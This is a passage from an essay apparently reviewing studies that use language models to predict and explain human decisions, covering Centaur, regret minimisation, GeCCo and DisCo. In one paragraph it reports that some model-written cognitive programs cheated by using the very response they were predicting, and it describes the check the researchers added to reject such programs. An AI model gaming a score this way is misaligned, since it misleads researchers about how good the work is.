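The predicted pattern is therefore about as common as it would be if the cues changed each sensitivity in an arbitrary direction. Sun and colleagues report that their estimates are precise and that every model consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, so the mixed results reflect real differences between models and between cues in the direction of the change, not random answering.

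Reasoning before answering helped consistently with only one kind of cue, and its effect with the others was mixed. When the prompt told the four Qwen3 models to focus either on enjoying the product or on completing the purchase, all four changed their weights as predicted, but only with reasoning switched on. That cue comes close to telling the model what to attend to.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence for the earlier step in the theory, in which people decide what kind of purchase they are making. They put eight other shopping questions, without answers, before a question that had no cue. When all eight described treats instead of practical purchases, the share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. This fits the theory, but it would also fit a model that just continues the theme of the preceding text. They caution that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

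They are more confident about differences in behaviour and conclude that the models' decision mechanisms are distinct from people's. The study supports this only if people change how they weigh price and quality on these questions, and no people answered them. It relies instead on earlier consumer research and a single theory of human choice, which Shleifer helped to develop. People who read the same cues might also fail to show the predicted pattern. In that case the theory would be wrong about people as well as models, and the two might be alike. The study does show that a model's average choice rates can all move in the human direction even when the model doesn't weigh price and quality in the way a leading explanation of the human effect requires.

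### What would count as evidence of a mechanism?

The easiest evidence to get comes from changing the task. If people refuse a bet because of the possible loss, removing the loss without altering the final amounts should change their answer. A proposed mechanism gains support when it predicts this change in advance and rival mechanisms don't. If people and an untuned model respond alike to many such changes, a shared mechanism becomes more plausible. But choices alone can't establish that the mechanism is shared, because a model could also have learned from text how people react to losses.

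Researchers can also record what people do before they choose. In one Psych-101 experiment, people compare two products that four experts have each rated 0 or 1. A person might use a rule called take-the-best. They check the experts from most to least reliable, stop at the first one who rates the products differently, and choose the product that expert rated higher. Binz and colleagues represent this rule as a weighted sum of all four ratings, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the sum favours the same product as a person who stops early.

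The pattern of occasional errors is the only thing in the choices that could reveal whether someone added up eight ratings or stopped after two. Eye tracking would show this much more directly, as would a display that hides each rating until the participant clicks on it. Response times would help too, because a person who stops early should take longer when the most reliable expert rates both products the same. Centaur has no counterpart to these measurements. As Orr and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how long any mental process takes, and its speed depends on the computer that runs it.

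Studying a model's internals is the best way to find out why the model works. Sun and colleagues recommend this to explain their own results, and Binz and colleagues plan to do it with Centaur. Researchers can look for activity in the network that tracks a quantity, such as the size of a possible loss, then alter that activity and see whether the model's predictions change, much as Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did with risk-taking in Gemma.

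None of this is direct evidence about people. Wang points out that a network may represent losses internally even when losses played no part in the human choice. Binz and colleagues propose to draw hypotheses from whatever they find inside Centaur and test them in new experiments with people. If a network turned out to treat an even chance as one in four, as B does, that would be a good reason to offer people the choice between \$58 and the gamble on \$100 or \$36.

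## What is an accurate but unexplained predictor good for?

A psychologist who wants to improve a theory can start with the choices it predicts worst. Many of these are noise, and an accurate predictor can help separate them from the choices the theory should have got right, even if nobody knows how the predictor works. For example, if someone who always takes the better bet presses the wrong key once, any sensible theory will get that choice badly wrong, and the theory shouldn't be changed to fit it.

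This method is scientific regret minimisation. For each choice $c_t$, it compares the probabilities that the predictor and the theory gave to what the person did:

$$\text{regret}_t = \ln p_{\text{predictor}}(c_t) - \ln p_{\text{theory}}(c_t)$$

Suppose the theory gave one choice a probability of 0.1 and another 0.2. The theory's error is larger on the first choice. But if the predictor also gave that choice 0.1, the regret is zero and the choice was probably a slip. If the predictor gave the second choice 0.9, the regret is 1.5, so something made that choice predictable and the theory missed it.

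*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) demonstrates the method on part of the Moral Machine dataset, a public collection of roughly forty million moral decisions. The researchers used it to find three patterns in moral judgement, including the dehumanisation of criminals, and then confirmed all three independently. Few experiments have enough data to train such a predictor from scratch, so Binz and colleagues tried using Centaur instead.

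### Four experts and two products

Binz and colleagues use the example of the Psych-101 experiment on products rated by four experts, whose reliability ranges from 0.9 to 0.6. They first gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain each participant's strategy. In one explanation that caught their attention, the participant picks the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follows the most reliable expert.

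They turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability the model gave to all the choices together. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter adds two points. The new rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5.

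Next, they inspected the ten choices with the highest regret. In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was favoured by a more reliable expert. The rule uses the experts' reliability only when the products tie on positive ratings, so it predicts the other product in all these cases.

Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the either-or rule with a blend of two strategies: take-the-best, which follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, and counting the ratings equally. A parameter $\sigma$, fitted for each person, sets the weight on take-the-best, and the rest goes to equal counting. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

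The blend's predictions, unlike Centaur's, are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the best expert favours product A and the two least reliable favour B. Counting gives B a lead of 1, while the take-the-best weights (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) give A a lead of 0.625. With $\sigma = 0.8$, A's net lead is $0.8 \times 0.625 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.3$, so the blend predicts that the person will usually choose A. If all three of the other experts favour B, A's net lead is $0.8 \times 0.125 - 0.2 \times 2 = -0.3$, and the blend predicts that the person will usually choose B.

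This is a good demonstration, but a small one. The dataset has fewer than 100 participants, and Binz and colleagues used only the tenth they had held out, so the analysis probably covers fewer than ten people. They also scored the blend on the same people whose choices had suggested it. AIC penalizes the extra parameter but doesn't correct for choosing a formula after looking at the errors.

Their conclusion that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings is also doubtful. With $\sigma = 0.8$, the blend is itself a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so someone who adds up the ratings with those weights would make exactly the same choices. The result counts against the weights in the original study (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but not against the idea that people add up weighted ratings.

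Fine-tuning seems to have mattered here. In the preprint by Binz and colleagues, Centaur's NLL on this task is 0.062 and untuned Llama's is 0.150. If their AICs differ by the same ratio, Llama's would be about 176, hardly better than DeepSeek-R1's rule, so Llama would have been a poor guide to that rule's mistakes. Centaur was trained on other participants in the same experiment, so the example doesn't show that the method works on a new experiment. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) automates the procedure by having a reasoning model revise the theory wherever Centaur exposes a gap, but its demonstration also uses a choice between options with several attributes.

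### Language models that write the theory

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) search for theories without using Centaur. Their system, GeCCo, gives a post-trained language model a description of the task, some participants' data and a simple program as a template. The language model then writes three cognitive models as Python code. Ordinary software fits their parameters to other participants' choices, and the best model so far goes into the next prompt. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best model overall on a third group of people.

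They score the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which works like AIC except that each parameter adds $\ln n$ points, where $n$ is the number of choices. The last two columns of the table give the total NLL per participant, and lower scores are better throughout.

| Task | BIC, best published model | BIC, GeCCo | NLL, GeCCo | NLL, Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products rated by four experts | 52.0 | 39.4 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
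| Bandit that shows both payouts | 85.2 | 78.0 | 26.2 | 53.6 |
| Two-step task | 437.4 | 432.5 | 214.1 | 206.0 |
| Learning with a memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 | 120.7 | 127.4 |

The products data come from the same study that Binz and colleagues used. GeCCo's winning model has one parameter that moves it between counting the ratings, weighting them by reliability, and using take-the-best, so the model is very close to the blend. A language model with no fine-tuning on human choices, combined with a conventional fitting program, therefore produced much the same theory.

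GeCCo leads on that task because its model is simpler. If the model has two parameters, the published figures imply a BIC penalty of about 4.6 points per parameter. The best earlier model has three more parameters, which add about 14 points, slightly more than the whole gap of 12.6. The earlier model therefore fits the choices at least as well, but only by using a separate weight for each expert. On the two-step task, the difference in BIC isn't statistically significant.

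Readable code can still contain errors that people overlook. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran GeCCo with a smaller language model on three tasks. On each task, only three of the five runs ended with a valid program. Some invalid programs used the participant's response to calculate the probability of that response. Others calculated the score wrongly, for example with probabilities that didn't add up to one.

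This kind of cheating can make a program appear to predict well. Kwon and colleagues built a similar system, DisCo, that automatically rejects programs that use information from the future or from the choice they are predicting. When they switched this check off in one version of the two-step task, the average BIC improved from 221 to 199, though it varied much more between runs.

With the check on, DisCo produced an alternative to a standard account of reward learning. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises, while DisCo's model explains them by how fast people forget the value of options they haven't chosen. Researchers can test DisCo's model directly, because it predicts that the longer people have left an option alone, the slower they will be to choose it when it becomes the best one.

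It is less clear how original these theories are. GeCCo's best model for the two-step task resembles one considered in the study that supplied the data. Rmus and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised the prompts, but they used LogProber, which can't detect whether a model has learned the ideas in a paper. They also showed that GeCCo can recover the rules behind artificial data, though these were textbook rules such as take-the-best. An untuned model is enough to propose theories, because they are then kept or discarded according to how well they fit the human data, but it may mostly recombine what psychologists have already written.

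### How much is left to explain?

To know when to stop improving a theory, a psychologist also needs to know the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet propose estimating it with fine-tuned models. Their eight Qwen3 and Llama models score between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101, although the largest has 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. Centaur, which is larger still, scores 0.524. Doubling the training set also helped less each time, improving the largest model's score by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

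This apparent ceiling may not be real, because these models share their training data, training method and basic design, and could all be missing the same thing. CORE, which has a different design, predicted choices better than a Transformer trained on the same transcripts. Rmus and colleagues treat Centaur's score as a stand-in for the best possible one, but on a bandit task GeCCo's program had half Centaur's NLL. The program's parameters were probably fitted to the same choices it was scored on, which would give it an advantage. But fitting a handful of parameters usually lowers the total NLL by only a few points, and the gap was 27, so Centaur must have been far from the ceiling on that task.

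A predictor's score strictly shows only that people are at least that predictable. It becomes a useful estimate of the ceiling when researchers have checked the predictor on the same kind of experiment and very different models can't beat its score. On experiments outside Psych-101, the scores of Oh and Gobet's eight models range from 0.788 to 1.033, so the estimated ceiling would depend heavily on which model a researcher used.

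An untuned model can still show that a theory is incomplete if it predicts new choices better than the theory does from the same information. Predicting them worse doesn't show that the theory is complete, because an untuned model can miss patterns that exist. Untuned Llama, for example, did worse than guessing on some gambles that Centaur predicted quite well. Estimating the ceiling on predictive accuracy therefore requires fine-tuning.

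### Reasons that improve the prediction

In their reinforcement-learning study, Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that would predict choices and also give reasons for them in plain English. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small post-trained model, on the gambles in choices13k. For each problem the model wrote 12 answers, each with some reasoning followed by the percentage of people it expected to choose each option. The main reward for an answer was

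$$R = 1 - |o - p|$$

where $o$ is the predicted share choosing option B and $p$ is the actual share. Suppose 71% of people chose B, and three answers predict 60%, 70% and 90%. Their rewards are 0.89, 0.99 and 0.81. Training compares each reward with the group's average, so it makes the second answer more likely, including its reasoning, and the other two less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, apart from a small bonus for writing some before the prediction.

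On 1,462 test problems, this cut the mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.0148. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the percentages without reasoning, reached 0.0144, and a version modelled on Centaur's training reached 0.0155. The differences among the three weren't statistically significant, so adding written reasons didn't measurably reduce accuracy. It did take more computing time, 80 hours on four graphics processors compared with about five hours on one.

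Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reasons mattered by swapping them between the original model and the trained one. They removed the final prediction from each model's answer and had the other model complete it.

| Model making the prediction | Error with its own reasons | Error with the other model's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 0.015 | 0.070 |

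Nearly all the improvement transferred to the other model along with the reasoning text. This is good evidence that the text affects the prediction, but it doesn't show which part matters. If the reasoning ends with a remark like "most people will prefer B", the other model could just be converting that remark into a number. A more precise test would change one reason at a time, for example by reversing which option has the higher expected value, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

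Even when a model's reasons clearly improve its prediction, they may not be the participant's reasons. Suppose participants choose between a certain \$27 and a gamble that pays \$25 with probability 0.9 and \$92 otherwise. A model might calculate that the gamble is worth \$31.70 on average and correctly predict that most people will take it. A participant might take it without multiplying anything, just because it risks only \$2 for a chance at \$92. The model also predicts a percentage for the whole group, whose members may have chosen for quite different reasons.

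Zhu and colleagues counted the ideas in the model's reasoning and found that expected value and risk aversion came up most often. They suggest that theorists pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. I think the count is weak evidence for that, because an idea can appear in a model's reasoning without affecting its answer. Risk aversion sometimes came up even in the version they trained on choices made by an expected-value rule.

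Fine-tuning is essential for this use. Without it, the model's error is 0.069, which is probably worse than predicting an even split every time. The starting model also has to be good enough. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, still had an error of 0.053 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas the model already has, so a model trained before prospect theory existed probably wouldn't have invented it.

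### Trying out an experiment on a model

Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to plan experiments, by finding the design with the largest effect or estimating how many participants a study needs. They haven't tested this against pilot studies with people. Centaur would have to generate every choice itself, so accurately predicting people's choices on individual trials isn't enough for this use.

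Which errors matter depends on the decision. If a researcher only wants to know which of two designs has the larger effect, a model that doubles every effect will still give the right answer. But a researcher who uses the doubled effect to choose a sample size will recruit only a quarter of the people required, because the number needed is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is Cohen's $d$. A study planned to have an 80% chance of finding the effect would then have only about a 29% chance.

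Before relying on a model, researchers should have it simulate earlier experiments of the same kind whose human results it is unlikely to have seen, and check the quantity they plan to use. If they want to rank designs, they should count how often the model picks the design that worked better with people. Ten pairs of designs would be a reasonable minimum, since random guessing gets at least seven right 17% of the time but at least nine right only 1% of the time. If they want to choose sample sizes, they should compare the simulated effects and the spread of the simulated answers with the human values.

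An untuned model that passes the ranking test is good enough for choosing between designs. Choosing a sample size probably requires a model trained on human results, or a correction based on human data, because the leading models that Ye and colleagues tested badly misjudged effect sizes. Fine-tuning on individual choices doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Centaur was slow to adjust to the reversal in the slot-machine task. Binz and colleagues recommend Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur that runs on free hardware, for prototyping. But they report that it performs less well on experiments unlike those in its training data, and a new design may well be unlike them.
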